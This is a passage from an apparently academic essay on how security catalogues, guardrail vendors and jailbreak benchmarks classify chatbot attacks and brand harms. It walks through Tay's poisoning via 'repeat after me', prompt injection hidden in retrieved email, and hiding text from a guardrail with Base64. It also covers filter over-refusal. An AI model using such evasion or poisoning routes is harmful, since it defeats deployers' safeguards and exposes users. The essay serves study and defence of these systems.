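Whether people accept a company's claim that it was attacked depends on the audience, and the four companies had uneven success. Some journalists repeated Microsoft's account of Tay. OpenAI's claim led a court to ask for more evidence. Musk's claim was the least successful, at least with officials. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop and later told Reuters that the company had deflected responsibility, according to BusinessWorld. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok, and the EU banned AI tools that undress people, effective December 2026.

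British law leaves particularly little room for the defence that a hostile user was to blame. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that people will use their services to commit certain crimes, including intimate image abuse, so a platform should already have planned for hostile users. The regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, by which time the regulator had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, including the duty to carry out a proper risk assessment.

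## How security catalogues came to list reputational harm

A threat catalogue is a public list of what attackers try to achieve and how they go about it, and its entries can shape what security teams do for years. The best known is ATT&CK, released in 2015 by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. Its tactics are attackers' goals, such as getting into a network, and its techniques are ways of reaching them, such as sending a fake email to steal a password. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites an October 2020 survey in which more than 80 per cent of companies used ATT&CK in their security response programmes.

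A security team usually starts with the entries that seem most relevant to its organisation. Testers imitate each technique, and the team records whether its defences stopped, detected or missed the attempt. The misses become a list of things to fix or buy, and security vendors advertise which entries their products cover. A manager can therefore get money more easily for a listed harm than an unlisted one. Paris School scholars found security in routines and databases more than in speeches. Catalogues fit that view because once a threat has an entry, nobody needs to make a speech declaring it a threat.

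### Website defacement

Security teams dealt with attacks on reputation long before chatbots. In website defacement, for example, an intruder replaces an organisation's web page with their own message. MITRE's *Defacement* (2020) lists attacks on public sites as External Defacement, a technique under the tactic "Impact". MITRE includes political messaging and intimidation among the attackers' aims, and adds that users may come to distrust the site. Its largest example dates from 2019, when Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments have linked to Russian military intelligence, defaced about 15,000 websites belonging to Georgian government bodies, companies and other organisations.

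The Georgian case was an attack because the intruders broke in and deceived visitors about who was speaking. The harm went beyond embarrassment, since visitors had reason to wonder what else the intruders had reached. MITRE notes that a defaced page can also set up later attacks, such as infecting visitors' computers.

A chatbot's racist reply resembles website defacement in that offensive words appear under an organisation's name against its wishes. But defacement normally requires a break-in. MITRE suggests detecting it by looking for someone overwriting the site's files after stealing a password or exploiting a flaw, and limiting the damage by keeping backups. Neither measure does much to protect a chatbot that anyone can talk to. Restoring a backup would have removed whatever Microsoft's Tay had learned from its users, but they could have taught it the same things again. A website's owner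 can fix the flaw an intruder used without shutting out readers, whereas Tay's users manipulated it through the conversations Microsoft had built it to have.

### From "average users" to "adversaries"

The first people to catalogue attacks on AI borrowed the word "defacing". In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Airbus, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which extended ATT&CK to machine learning. They wanted a common vocabulary for a problem that most firms thought lay in the future. Dark Reading reported that only three of 28 companies Microsoft had surveyed thought they had the tools to secure their machine learning systems. The group identified attackers' techniques from real cases, including Tay.

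The matrix's *Case Studies Page* says that "average users of Twitter" coordinated "with the intent of defacing Tay bot". It calls this a coordinated attack and cites only Microsoft's apology. Its introduction to the cases lists "average user" as one of four kinds of people behind them, alongside security researchers, machine learning researchers and a fully equipped red team (specialists who attack a system to test it). The page also gives chatbots as an example of applications that are not security-sensitive.

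The matrix grew into MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020). In the 2026 edition of its data file, the sentence about Tay has a new subject: "Adversaries were able to coordinate with the intent of defacing Tay bot". Separate fields list the actor as "4chan Users" and the reporter as Microsoft.

MITRE divides the episode into four steps. The adversaries first gain access to the model, in this case through the ability to message Tay on Twitter. They then exploit the fact that Tay learns from its conversations. Next, they skew its data with racist language, using a "repeat after me" command that makes the chatbot repeat whatever they type. Finally, Tay produces such language unprompted in conversations with "innocent users".

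Two of these steps sound more like a break-in than they were. Attackers ordinarily have to work to gain access, but Tay was open to everyone on Twitter. And a chatbot that repeats a sentence on command has not necessarily learned from it. The final step is better evidence of an attack, because Tay sent abuse to people who had done nothing to provoke it.

The new wording is accurate, and naming 4chan users is more precise than a phrase that could mean anyone on Twitter. The most likely reason for the change is that an editor made the entry match the rest of the catalogue, where nearly every technique begins with something adversaries may do. But someone who reads that average users corrupted a chatbot may ask why the product let them. That question comes up less readily with "adversaries", because MITRE uses the word for everyone from pranksters to APT28, a Russian state-backed group whose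 malware used a language model to write commands in 2025.

### Reputational harm becomes a technique

MITRE added an entry called External Harms to ATLAS in October 2022. It covers adversaries who abuse their access to a "victim system" to cause harm outside that system. On 25 October 2023, MITRE created entries beneath it for financial, reputational, societal and user harm, along with entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks elsewhere in ATLAS. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and companies were starting to use chatbots with customers.

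All of these entries are still in the 2026 file. MITRE writes that reputational harm "involves a degradation of public perception and trust in organizations", and gives scandals and false impersonations as examples. Impersonating a company deceives the public about it, but a scandal may reveal something true that the company wanted to hide. On this definition, a journalist who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice causes reputational harm just as an impersonator does. MITRE presumably does not mean to include journalists, but they are excluded only because the parent entry is about adversaries. A company can decide who its adversaries are, as OpenAI did when it accused the New York Times of hacking.

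MITRE distinguishes who is harmed more carefully than most company statements do. Its entry for user harm covers losses to individual victims rather than to the organisation, and its example of societal harm is exposing children to vulgar content. A team that uses these entries properly has to say who was hurt, and can record that an incident damaged only the company's image.

However, MITRE does not apply the reputational entry to Tay. It puts the final step under Erode AI Model Integrity, which treats the harm as damage to the model. The file also grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It grades reputational harm as demonstrated, and financial, societal and user harm as realized. This suggests that MITRE has seen tests showing how an attack could harm a reputation but has not filed a real attack under that heading, even though Tay is in the same file. The Tay entry is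 three years older than the category, which may explain the omission, though MITRE revised the entry as recently as August 2025.

### Cisco's combined framework

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has combined attacks and unwanted content in a single framework. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 objectives, defined as the goals or motives behind attacks. Under these are 40 attack techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. A separate list has 25 types of harmful content in five groups.

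| Group | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and hacking | 2 | Malware; help with breaking into systems |
| Safety harms and toxicity | 16 | Profanity; animal abuse; hate speech; child exploitation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Integrity compromise | 4 | Hallucinations; unauthorised medical advice |
| Intellectual property compromise | 2 | Copyright infringement; confidential business data |
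| Privacy attacks | 1 | Personal, health and payment data |

The 16 types in this group range from swearing that embarrasses a shop to instructions for a nerve agent. They are not equally urgent, and Chang and colleagues tell organisations to choose what to monitor according to their own business and how much risk they will accept. A shop that follows this advice will probably, and sensibly, filter swearing first. A single score for all 16 types would be misleading, because a model could improve its score on "safety harms" by swearing less.

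Damage to reputation is not itself one of the 19 objectives or the 25 types. It is covered indirectly, through types such as profanity, which seldom cause other serious harm. The selection method may have favoured such types. Chang and colleagues drew on research, public datasets, published standards and existing guardrail products, and considered how severe each kind of content was and how feasible it was to detect. Profanity is fairly easy to detect, since a list of words catches much of it.

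Chang and colleagues also say that harmful outputs are "not necessarily the result of adversarial attacks". They join the lists anyway, mainly because attackers combine the two kinds of harm. For example, an attacker might use prompt injection to get past a content filter while stealing training data, or jailbreak a model to make it write hate speech. A tester who has both lists can try every kind of jailbreak against every kind of content. They add that developers, security staff and compliance officers need a common language, and that the framework can guide investment towards the most important risks.

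Although these are good reasons for using two lists together, Chang and colleagues merge them in the appendix. The fifteenth attacker objective is "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", and all 25 content types reappear beneath it as subtechniques. More than a fifth of the framework's 112 subtechniques, its detailed variants of attacks, are therefore kinds of output. Under this framework, a hallucination is both something that may happen without an attacker and a method of attack. So is unauthorised medical advice, although the person who asks for it is more likely to be a worried patient than an attacker.

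The reason may be that a single set of codes is easier to build into software. But a dashboard that shows only the code omits the caveat about harm that involves no attacker.

Chang and colleagues also compare their work with rival catalogues. For coverage of content safety, they give a "No" to ATLAS and to the list from OWASP, the software security non-profit, a "Partial" to the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a "Yes" to their own framework. They treat wider coverage as better, which suits a company that sells protection against both security and content safety problems. The "No" is also hard on OWASP, whose list already included false statements by language models.

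### Reputation in the OWASP and NIST lists

OWASP ranks the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the ninth entry in the 2025 edition, lists reputational damage as a possible consequence of misinformation, alongside security breaches and legal liability. Reputational damage fits better there than in a list of attackers' techniques, because it can happen without an attacker. One of OWASP's examples is Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit because its chatbot gave travellers false information.

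The OWASP entry nevertheless ends with two "Example Attack Scenarios". In the first, attackers find out which non-existent software packages a coding assistant tends to recommend, publish malicious packages under those names, and wait for programmers to install them. This attack exploits an ordinary error by the assistant. In the second, a company deploys a medical chatbot that is not accurate enough, patients come to harm, and the company loses in court. OWASP lists this as an attack scenario even though it correctly notes that there is "no need for an active attacker" for the company to suffer reputational and financial damage.

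For its next edition, published in August 2026, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. The experts put prompt injection first, as they had in both earlier editions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation was among the most common kinds of incident but ranked only seventh.

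OWASP says that few successful prompt injection attacks become public because teams work so hard to prevent them. That may well be right, and a simple count also ignores how serious each incident was. But a low count is equally consistent with the danger being smaller than the experts believe. The experts' ranking is therefore stronger evidence of what security teams worry about and pay for than of where most harm occurs.

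Expert opinion and incidents matched most closely on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, whom OWASP quotes in its announcement. An application has excessive agency if it can do more than its job requires, and this risk rose from sixth place to third on OWASP's list. The risk exists even without an attacker. An assistant with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones because somebody tricked it or because it misunderstood a request, and removing the permission prevents both. OWASP can easily include such cases because its list mostly covers weaknesses in applications, whereas ATLAS lists things adversaries do.

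NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks, so hallucinations that involve no attacker fall outside its scope. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. The OECD summarises these goals as violating a system's availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, which it does not list for predictive systems such as spam filters. Damage to reputation is not one of the four goals, though an attacker could cause it by pursuing any of them. In a presentation, Vassilev described adversarial risk as one of two general categories and defined it as "deliberate actions by motivated adversaries", which excludes accidents.

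### Are jailbreaks vulnerabilities?

In NIST's scheme, jailbreaks fit best under misuse. Attacks on availability, integrity or privacy damage a system or expose its data, whereas a jailbroken system produces output its maker had forbidden, though it may still run normally and leak nothing.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue treats jailbreaks as a step towards more serious harm. The possible results in its jailbreak entry include leaked data, malicious commands, phishing messages and misuse of an AI agent's tools, but not screenshots of the model's output. ATLAS has separate entries for jailbreaking and prompt injection, so Pillar Security oversimplifies when it reports that ATLAS treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The two do overlap, because MITRE's description of direct prompt injection includes users who make a model generate harmful content.

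OWASP's 2025 list, by contrast, puts jailbreaks under prompt injection. The 2026 definition is broader still, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that it covers input that changes a model's behaviour whether the user is legitimate or malicious. That would also include accidents such as Willison's gerbil chatbot.

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies fix software flaws, used the ordinary procedure for such flaws to report two jailbreaks. It published a vulnerability note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). A vulnerability note is a public notice that describes a flaw and records what each vendor has said about it. Both jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and several other services with almost the same wording. The center had told most of the companies about them on 6 March,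 seven weeks before it published the note.

The note described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own". It warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get instructions about drugs, weapons, phishing or malware, and that the same methods worked across the industry. It did not include embarrassment to the vendors among the effects it described, so it supports treating some jailbreaks as a security matter on grounds other than reputation.

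The center wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services. The note has entries for seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but contains a statement from only one, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek said the supposedly secret information in the example it received was a hallucination, so nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the method "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note's description names DeepSeek among the affected services.

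Microsoft had said that an attack on Tay exploited a vulnerability. DeepSeek accepted the word "attack", which describes what a user did, but rejected "vulnerability", which would have implied a flaw in its product's design. Companies rely on a similar distinction in their bug bounty rules, which determine what they will pay outsiders to report.

### An adversary for every harm

There are good reasons to list reputational harm in security catalogues. Defacement shows that some attackers do aim at an organisation's public standing, and the 4chan users who targeted Tay wanted a spectacle. Incident response teams also need shared names for attacks. If one person really did try to jailbreak the chatbots of more than a dozen Sierra clients in a week, other chatbot suppliers would have wanted a warning. Without a shared name, one supplier might log such a campaign as an attack and another as a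 run of strange customer complaints. Chang and colleagues propose adding attacks on AI to STIX and TAXII, standards that security teams already use to describe threats and share the descriptions.

ATLAS case studies have a field for the actor, which causes problems when a catalogue of adversaries is also used for harms that have none. One case study concerns Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had misconfigured its source code store so that an outsider could register an account and reach the company's credentials. The 2020 *Case Studies Page* noted that nobody had used any adversarial machine learning techniques. In the current file, MITRE classifies the case as an incident and gives the actor as "Researchers at spiderSilk", the security firm that found the mistake. The entry is not false, since the researchers did get in, but it lists them in the same field as the 4chan users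 who corrupted Tay.

When the matrix came out in 2020, Charles Clancy of MITRE Labs warned against seeing attackers everywhere. He told Dark Reading that people in the power industry say the most dangerous adversaries of the electric grid are squirrels. A squirrel can cut off a town's electricity, but it has no objective or technique for a security team to look up. Air Canada's chatbot also did damage without an attacker. An airline that recorded AI failures only in the ATLAS format would have to leave the event out or name someone as the actor, most obviously the customer who had asked the chatbot a question.

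Organisations can avoid that choice by recording harm separately from attacks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, accepts cases whether or not anyone caused them on purpose. The Tay episode appears there as "Incident 6: TayBot" and in MITRE's ATLAS as "Tay Poisoning", in an entry that cites the database.

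## How guardrail products join brand protection to attack defence

Security catalogues list what can go wrong with a chatbot, and many companies buy guardrails to catch these problems while customers are using it. The same guardrail may check for an attacker's hidden instructions and a customer's swear words, and vendors often sell both checks as one security product.

### One message through a guardrail

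Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a guardrail that Google sells to businesses. In one example, a shopper asks a company's support chatbot, "How does your product compare to Competitor X?" The application sends the question to Model Armor before the chatbot's language model receives it. One detector checks for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, while others check for credit card numbers, hate speech, sexual content or links to phishing sites. Many such detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category.

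The shopper's question would pass all these checks. But the company has also added a rule against discussing competitors, so Model Armor blocks either the question or any answer that names the competitor. The shopper might see the message "I can only provide information about our products." Without that rule, the model would have written an answer, and Model Armor would have run its checks again on that answer before the shopper saw it.

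The company sets the confidence level at which a detector flags text. Model Armor's "High" setting flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags text with even a slight sign of one. The lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages.

Blocking is only one possible response. Amazon's cloud customers can mask personal details and let the rest of an answer through, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. Google's customers can log a violation without stopping the message, which lets them test a rule before enforcing it. The cybersecurity company Check Point leaves the choice to the customer's own application. Its *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* lists blocking the message, warning the user and notifying the security team among the possible responses.

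Check Point also advises customers not to tell possible attackers that they have been detected, but to give helpful guidance to users who break a content rule by accident. The guardrail always returns a yes-or-no flag and can add a breakdown of which detectors responded. An application that reads only the flag cannot follow both pieces of advice, because it cannot tell an attempted attack from a content violation such as swearing.

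AI agents, which can use tools such as email and databases, need more checks. Microsoft offers four checkpoints in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's message, the action an agent proposes to take, the data a tool returns, and the final answer. The check on returned data matters most for prompt injection, because an attacker can hide an instruction in an email the agent retrieves, and a filter applied only to the user's messages would miss it.

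Gaps in guardrails affect attackers and ordinary users differently. Model Armor checks each message separately from the rest of the conversation, and it does not decode text written in schemes such as Base64, which turns words into strings of apparently random characters. An attacker who knows this can use Base64 to hide text from Model Armor, which a shopper has no reason to do.

### One list of threats

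Vendors differ in how they group these detectors. The content filter in AWS's Bedrock Guardrails covers prompt attacks, including prompt injection, alongside hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. A separate word filter blocks profanity and up to 10,000 words or phrases the customer chooses, such as competitors' names, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*.

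Check Point sells a guardrail that came from Lakera, a start-up it bought in 2025, and calls everything the guardrail detects a threat. Check Point's *Getting Started with AI Guardrails* lists four kinds of "threats": prompt attacks, leaks of sensitive data, links to unknown sites, and content that is offensive, hateful, sexual, violent or vulgar. According to its *AI Guardrails Dashboard*, the product's main screen has a "Threats" tab for messages that set off a detector and shows a detection rate, the percentage of messages containing at least one threat.

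Check Point tells customers that the charts can reveal "spikes due to an attack". If a shop has turned on the detector for vulgar language, customers swearing about late deliveries could also cause a spike. Staff can open a log entry to see which detector was triggered, but the detection rate combines all the detectors. Customers on the more expensive plan can also send the logs to a security information and event management system, which collects warnings from across a company's network for security staff.

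Microsoft's guardrails cover much the same range, but its security alerts are narrower. In its guide to compliance and security in Foundry, Microsoft names only jailbreaks and prompt attacks as detections that trigger alerts in Defender, its security monitoring product. A company can therefore run all the checks together and still send its security team only the suspected attacks.

### Brand safety before chatbots

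Companies were paying to keep their names away from offensive words long before they had chatbots. Brand safety grew out of automated advertising, in which software buys space on web pages that the advertiser never sees. An airline's advertisement could appear beside a terrorist video, which would embarrass the airline and send money to whoever made the video.

*Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the advertising industry's 2012 guidelines on checking where ads appear covered context, geography and fraud but never used the word "safety". The term took hold in 2017, after *The Times* of London found ads from large brands beside extremist videos on YouTube. More than 250 advertisers suspended their spending, and Google apologised and gave them more control over where their ads appeared. An automatic auction had placed the ads beside the videos without anyone attacking the advertisers,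 though the people who made the videos were dangerous in other ways.

In 2018 an association of American advertising agencies published a list of 13 categories of content for advertisers to avoid. The following year, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). In 2020 GARM published a "brand safety floor", a list of 11 kinds of content that no advertiser should pay for. It also graded lawful but sensitive material by risk so that each company could decide what suited its brand.

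*From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023), a peer-reviewed study of advertisers' influence on social media, found less choice in practice than this promised. YouTube, Meta and TikTok offered similar graded settings, and most advertisers probably kept the defaults. Meta and TikTok also used the same classification company, Zefr, which had based its categories on GARM's. According to Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM*, the federation disbanded GARM in August 2024, two days after X sued over it.

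Guardrails closely resemble these advertising tools. An advertising tool classifies a page, compares the result with the advertiser's settings, and refuses the page or reports it. A guardrail does the same with a message. Before Check Point bought it, Lakera also offered filters for four of the categories on GARM's list: hate speech, profanity, sexual content and weapons. The overlap does not prove that AI companies copied the advertisers, since social media moderators had similar lists.

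Advertising companies were also selling brand protection together with defence against criminals several years before anyone sold the same combination for chatbots. ExchangeWire's *Brand Safety in the Privacy-First Era* (2021) observed that brand safety typically went "hand-in-hand" with services that detect ad fraud, in which criminals use fake pages or fake visitors to collect advertisers' money.

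The advertising vendors have entered generative AI mainly through ads. In October 2026 Integral Ad Science began reporting on the brand safety of ads inside ChatGPT for a small group of advertisers, according to *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026). Its competitor DoubleVerify was developing a pilot with OpenAI at the same time. These companies assess what surrounds an ad and do not control what ChatGPT writes. Guardrails come mostly from cloud and cybersecurity companies, some of which have borrowed the term "brand safety" from advertising. On its product page *Model Armor*, Google Cloud tells marketing teams that the guardrail "helps ensure brand safety and integrity".

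The term changed meaning when it moved from advertising to chatbots. An advertiser can protect itself from other people's offensive words by placing its ad elsewhere, but a company whose own chatbot produces offensive words has to change what it tells its customers.

### What vendors call security and what they call safety

The vendors' documents show how vendors present their products, but cannot show how well the products work or whether customers think about them the same way. The table compares four of these documents.

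| Vendor and product | What it presents as security | What it presents as safety | Control over topics or brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Prompt injection, a "security vulnerability" | Hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content | Custom topics, such as a ban on discussing competitors |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | No separate group | Prompt attacks, as one category of harmful content | Denied topics; blocked words, such as competitors' names |
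| Microsoft, Foundry | Jailbreaks and prompt attacks, which raise Defender alerts | Hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm | None in the standard list of risks; customers can add categories |
| Check Point, AI Guardrails | Everything it detects, including vulgar language | No separate group | Rules that customers write in plain language |

AWS and Check Point both group brand protection with attack defence, but they label the combination differently. AWS introduced its prompt attack filter as one of two additional "safety categories", while Check Point describes content moderation as a "defense". A retailer could use either product to stop the same jailbreak and the same swear word, so the labels probably reflect the readers each vendor expects.

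A vendor can also say openly that it is protecting a company's image. *The Guardrails Hub*, Guardrails AI's online collection of 65 checks, has a category called "Brand risk". It includes checks for profanity, banned words, competitors' names and negative statements about a company called Sky Electric. It also includes "Detect Jailbreak", which is listed under two other headings as well, so the category still mixes brand protection with attack defence. But the page shows that vendors can label a competitor filter as a brand risk check, without referring to an attacker.

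Cisco separates security from safety more clearly in its sales brief than in its FAQ. The brief, Cisco (2025), puts prompt injection under security, leaked personal data under privacy, and profanity, harassment and violence under safety. The *AI Defense FAQ*, from the same summer, lists a "direct request" among the "attack prompts" that the product detects. Cisco defines this as a prompt that asks for inappropriate or toxic output without trying to disguise the intent.

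On that definition, the people who asked Grok to undress strangers were attacking Grok, and so is a teenager who asks a shop's chatbot for a dirty joke. A company may have good reasons to refuse both. But someone who gets an answer by simply asking has not defeated the chatbot's defences, and nobody can say whether a filter has failed until the company decides what the chatbot should refuse.

Check Point's *AI Guardrails* stretches the word "attack" in another way by warning that even trusted documents can contain "inadvertent prompt attacks". This would cover the release notes that made Willison's chatbot answer as a gerbil. The phrase is odd, since an attack normally requires an attacker, but the advice to check trusted documents too is sound.

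### Why vendors sell to the security department

A security department usually has staff who respond to alarms, suppliers the company has already approved, and a budget for filtering software. The team that runs a customer service chatbot may have none of these. A vendor selling a profanity filter therefore has practical reasons to approach the security department, even if the vendor does not consider profanity a security problem.

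Subscribers to Security Command Center, Google's product for monitoring cloud security, can run 3 billion tokens a month (a token is about four characters of text) through Model Armor at no extra charge. Bought separately, the same amount would cost about $300 a month. That is little for a large company, so the greater advantage may be that nobody has to get another supplier approved. In a sales summary, Google Cloud also promises less "tool fatigue", because staff can manage AI risks in the same console as other security risks. A single sentence in the summary describes a customer service chatbot for which Model Armor blocks "off-brand responses" and defends against prompt injection.

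Other vendors also write for security staff. Cisco's brief begins with the concerns of "security leaders" and says the product fits into their existing network controls. Check Point's four levels of sensitivity, from "Lenient" to "Paranoid", follow a scale that OWASP uses for web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites, so anyone who has run such a firewall will recognise them.

The department that buys a guardrail does not always write its rules. Cisco sells a tool called Policy Studio that helps a "policy owner" draft them. In Cisco's example, a bank's chatbot should explain how an American retirement account works but might not be allowed to say whether a customer should move savings into index funds, because US financial rules could treat that as personal investment advice. The tool prompts the policy owner to settle hard cases, such as advice in hypothetical form, and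 then publishes the rule to Cisco's security product. Hansen and Nissenbaum worried about technical experts taking over political questions, but in this case compliance staff still decide what the chatbot may say, and the security product enforces their decision.

There is little independent evidence about why customers buy guardrails. Vendors' surveys tend to cover security in general. In its brief, for example, Cisco cites its own survey on "AI-related security incidents" without saying how many involved an attacker and how many involved an embarrassing answer. It would be more useful to ask companies which detectors they have turned on, whose budget paid for them and who receives the alarms.

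This gap also matters for the theory, because a purchase from the security budget doesn't establish that the audience accepted the claim that an off-brand answer is a security threat. A finance director who approves a guardrail may care only about stolen data, and the competitor filter comes in the same package.

### Why one filter is cheaper

Vendors and buyers have good practical reasons to combine brand protection and attack defence in one product, despite complaints about mixing them. Every detector has to read the same text at the same moment, so a second product would mean another contract, another connection to the chatbot and a longer wait for each answer. Check Point recommends checking the whole exchange once, after the model has responded, because one request costs less and takes less time than several. The customer can later add a detector by changing a setting. When an attacker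 uses a jailbreak to get offensive content, a single product can look for both the jailbreak and the content together.

These are reasons to share the software, but a company can still set a different threshold for each detector and send different alarms to different people. Google suggests separate settings for users' messages and the model's answers. It says the most sensitive setting may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can be very damaging, but recommends against it for hate speech and similar categories because it would block too much harmless text.

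Defaults matter here, as they did in advertising. Check Point's default level is "Paranoid", which misses the fewest threats and raises the most false alarms. The company advises customers to begin by only monitoring, but a team that skips this step will start with the strictest level. Check Point says that about 6,000 representative examples are usually enough to adjust the detectors.

### A false alarm calculation

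An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages and 100 of them are hostile. A filter catches 95 per cent of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Messages | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 10,094 |

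Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.94 per cent. The filter correctly passes 99 per cent of harmless messages, but there are so many of them that false alarms far outnumber real ones. Checking every alarm at one minute each would take an analyst 168 hours, about a month of full-time work, and would not catch the five hostile messages the filter missed.

Even a better filter, one that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 10,000 hostile messages in the million, almost half of the original filter's alarms would be real. A determined attacker may send hundreds of messages, so a public chatbot under attack could be closer to that rate for a while.

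If a dashboard counted every alarm as a threat, the original example would show a detection rate of about 1 per cent. A manager could easily conclude that one customer in a hundred was hostile, when the true figure was one in ten thousand. Turning on a profanity detector would raise the rate further. If 1 per cent of messages contained swearing, the detector would add up to 10,000 entries, most of which would correctly identify swearing but hardly any of which would be attacks.

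### When filters block harmless requests

When a filter blocks messages instead of only logging them, each false alarm is an over-refusal, because a customer asks for something harmless and gets no answer. Vendors acknowledge the problem, but their guidance describes it in words rather than percentages. Google Cloud rates the risk of false alarms as very low at Model Armor's least sensitive setting, moderate at the middle setting and high at the most sensitive. Check Point tells customers to "expect false positives" at the third of its four levels.

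A single percentage for false alarms would be of limited use, because the rate depends on what a company's customers talk about. A filter for violent content would probably raise few false alarms at a shoe shop and many at a bookshop that sells crime novels. Google therefore tells customers to measure false alarms on their own typical messages.

The model behind the guardrail may also refuse requests. A company that adds a guardrail to a cautious model can get mistaken refusals from both, because a harmless request has to get past each one.

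Brand protection filters affect some people more than others. Lakera's filter for sexual content included sex education and wellness material, so a customer who turned it on could block a teenager's question about contraception along with pornography. Filtering has caused similar problems in advertising. Griffin cites an investigation that found YouTube removing ads from videos with words such as "gay" in them, but leaving the ads on otherwise identical videos without those words. Some creators responded by not labelling their videos, which made the videos harder for the intended audience to find. During the pandemic, brand safety tools also kept ads off pages about the coronavirus, so publishers lost income when they reported on it.

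The company that runs the filter may notice few of the messages it wrongly blocks. A customer whose chatbot refuses to discuss contraception will probably just leave, whereas one whose chatbot swears at them is likely to share a screenshot, which may lead to a newspaper article. Power's account of reputational risk would predict that managers tune the filter to prevent the swearing, because that is the mistake outsiders will blame them for. Google advises its customers to give users a way to report wrongly blocked messages, which would at least let managers count them.

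## How research benchmarks count harmful answers

Researchers test a model's defences with jailbreak benchmarks, which are standard sets of requests that the model should refuse. They count how often the model answers and usually report the result as an attack success rate. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, calls this the most widely used measure of language-model safety, but adds that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a successful attack.

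The term describes every forbidden answer as the result of a successful attack, whatever its subject. An insult and instructions for making a nerve agent each count as one success.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

To build a benchmark, researchers first write a list of forbidden requests, such as a request for a phishing email. They turn each one into test prompts, either by using it as it stands or by applying the jailbreak they want to test. The model responds, and a judge decides whether each response counts as a forbidden answer. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", or another language model. The formula is simple:

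attack success rate = forbidden answers ÷ attempts

A model that gives 30 forbidden answers in 200 attempts scores 15 per cent.

Many published success rates count requests instead of attempts, and a request counts as a success if any attempt at it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, examines a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for one jailbreak method and 31 per cent for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. If a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent. The paper compares the unequal number of attempts to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other.

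### What AdvBench and HarmBench contain

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a list of 520 short requests, in 2023, and many later studies have reused it. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), AdvBench's creators had no formal system of categories and decided themselves what was harmful. That review describes the list as hand-curated, but *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) says that a language model generated it. Generation by a model would explain why the list is repetitive, with 24 of the 520 requests asking for bomb-making instructions.

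Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) later built *HarmBench* as a broader and more consistent test, with 400 text requests and 110 that include an image. The table shows the topics of the text requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. The AdvBench figures are approximate because they come from *Safety Paradox* (2026), which used a language model to sort the requests. Most of the HarmBench figures come from *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), which used the 300 requests that do not concern copyright.

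| AdvBench (520) | Share | HarmBench text requests (400) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 56.9% | Copyright | 25.0% |
| Hate speech | 18.7% | Cybercrime | 16.8% |
| Malware | 8.5% | Illegal activities | 16.3% |
| Fraud | 8.5% | Misinformation | 16.3% |
| Physical harm | 3.1% | Chemical and biological weapons, and drugs | 14.0% |
| Economic harm | 2.9% | Harassment and bullying | 6.3% |
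| Privacy violation | 1.5% | General harm | 5.5% |

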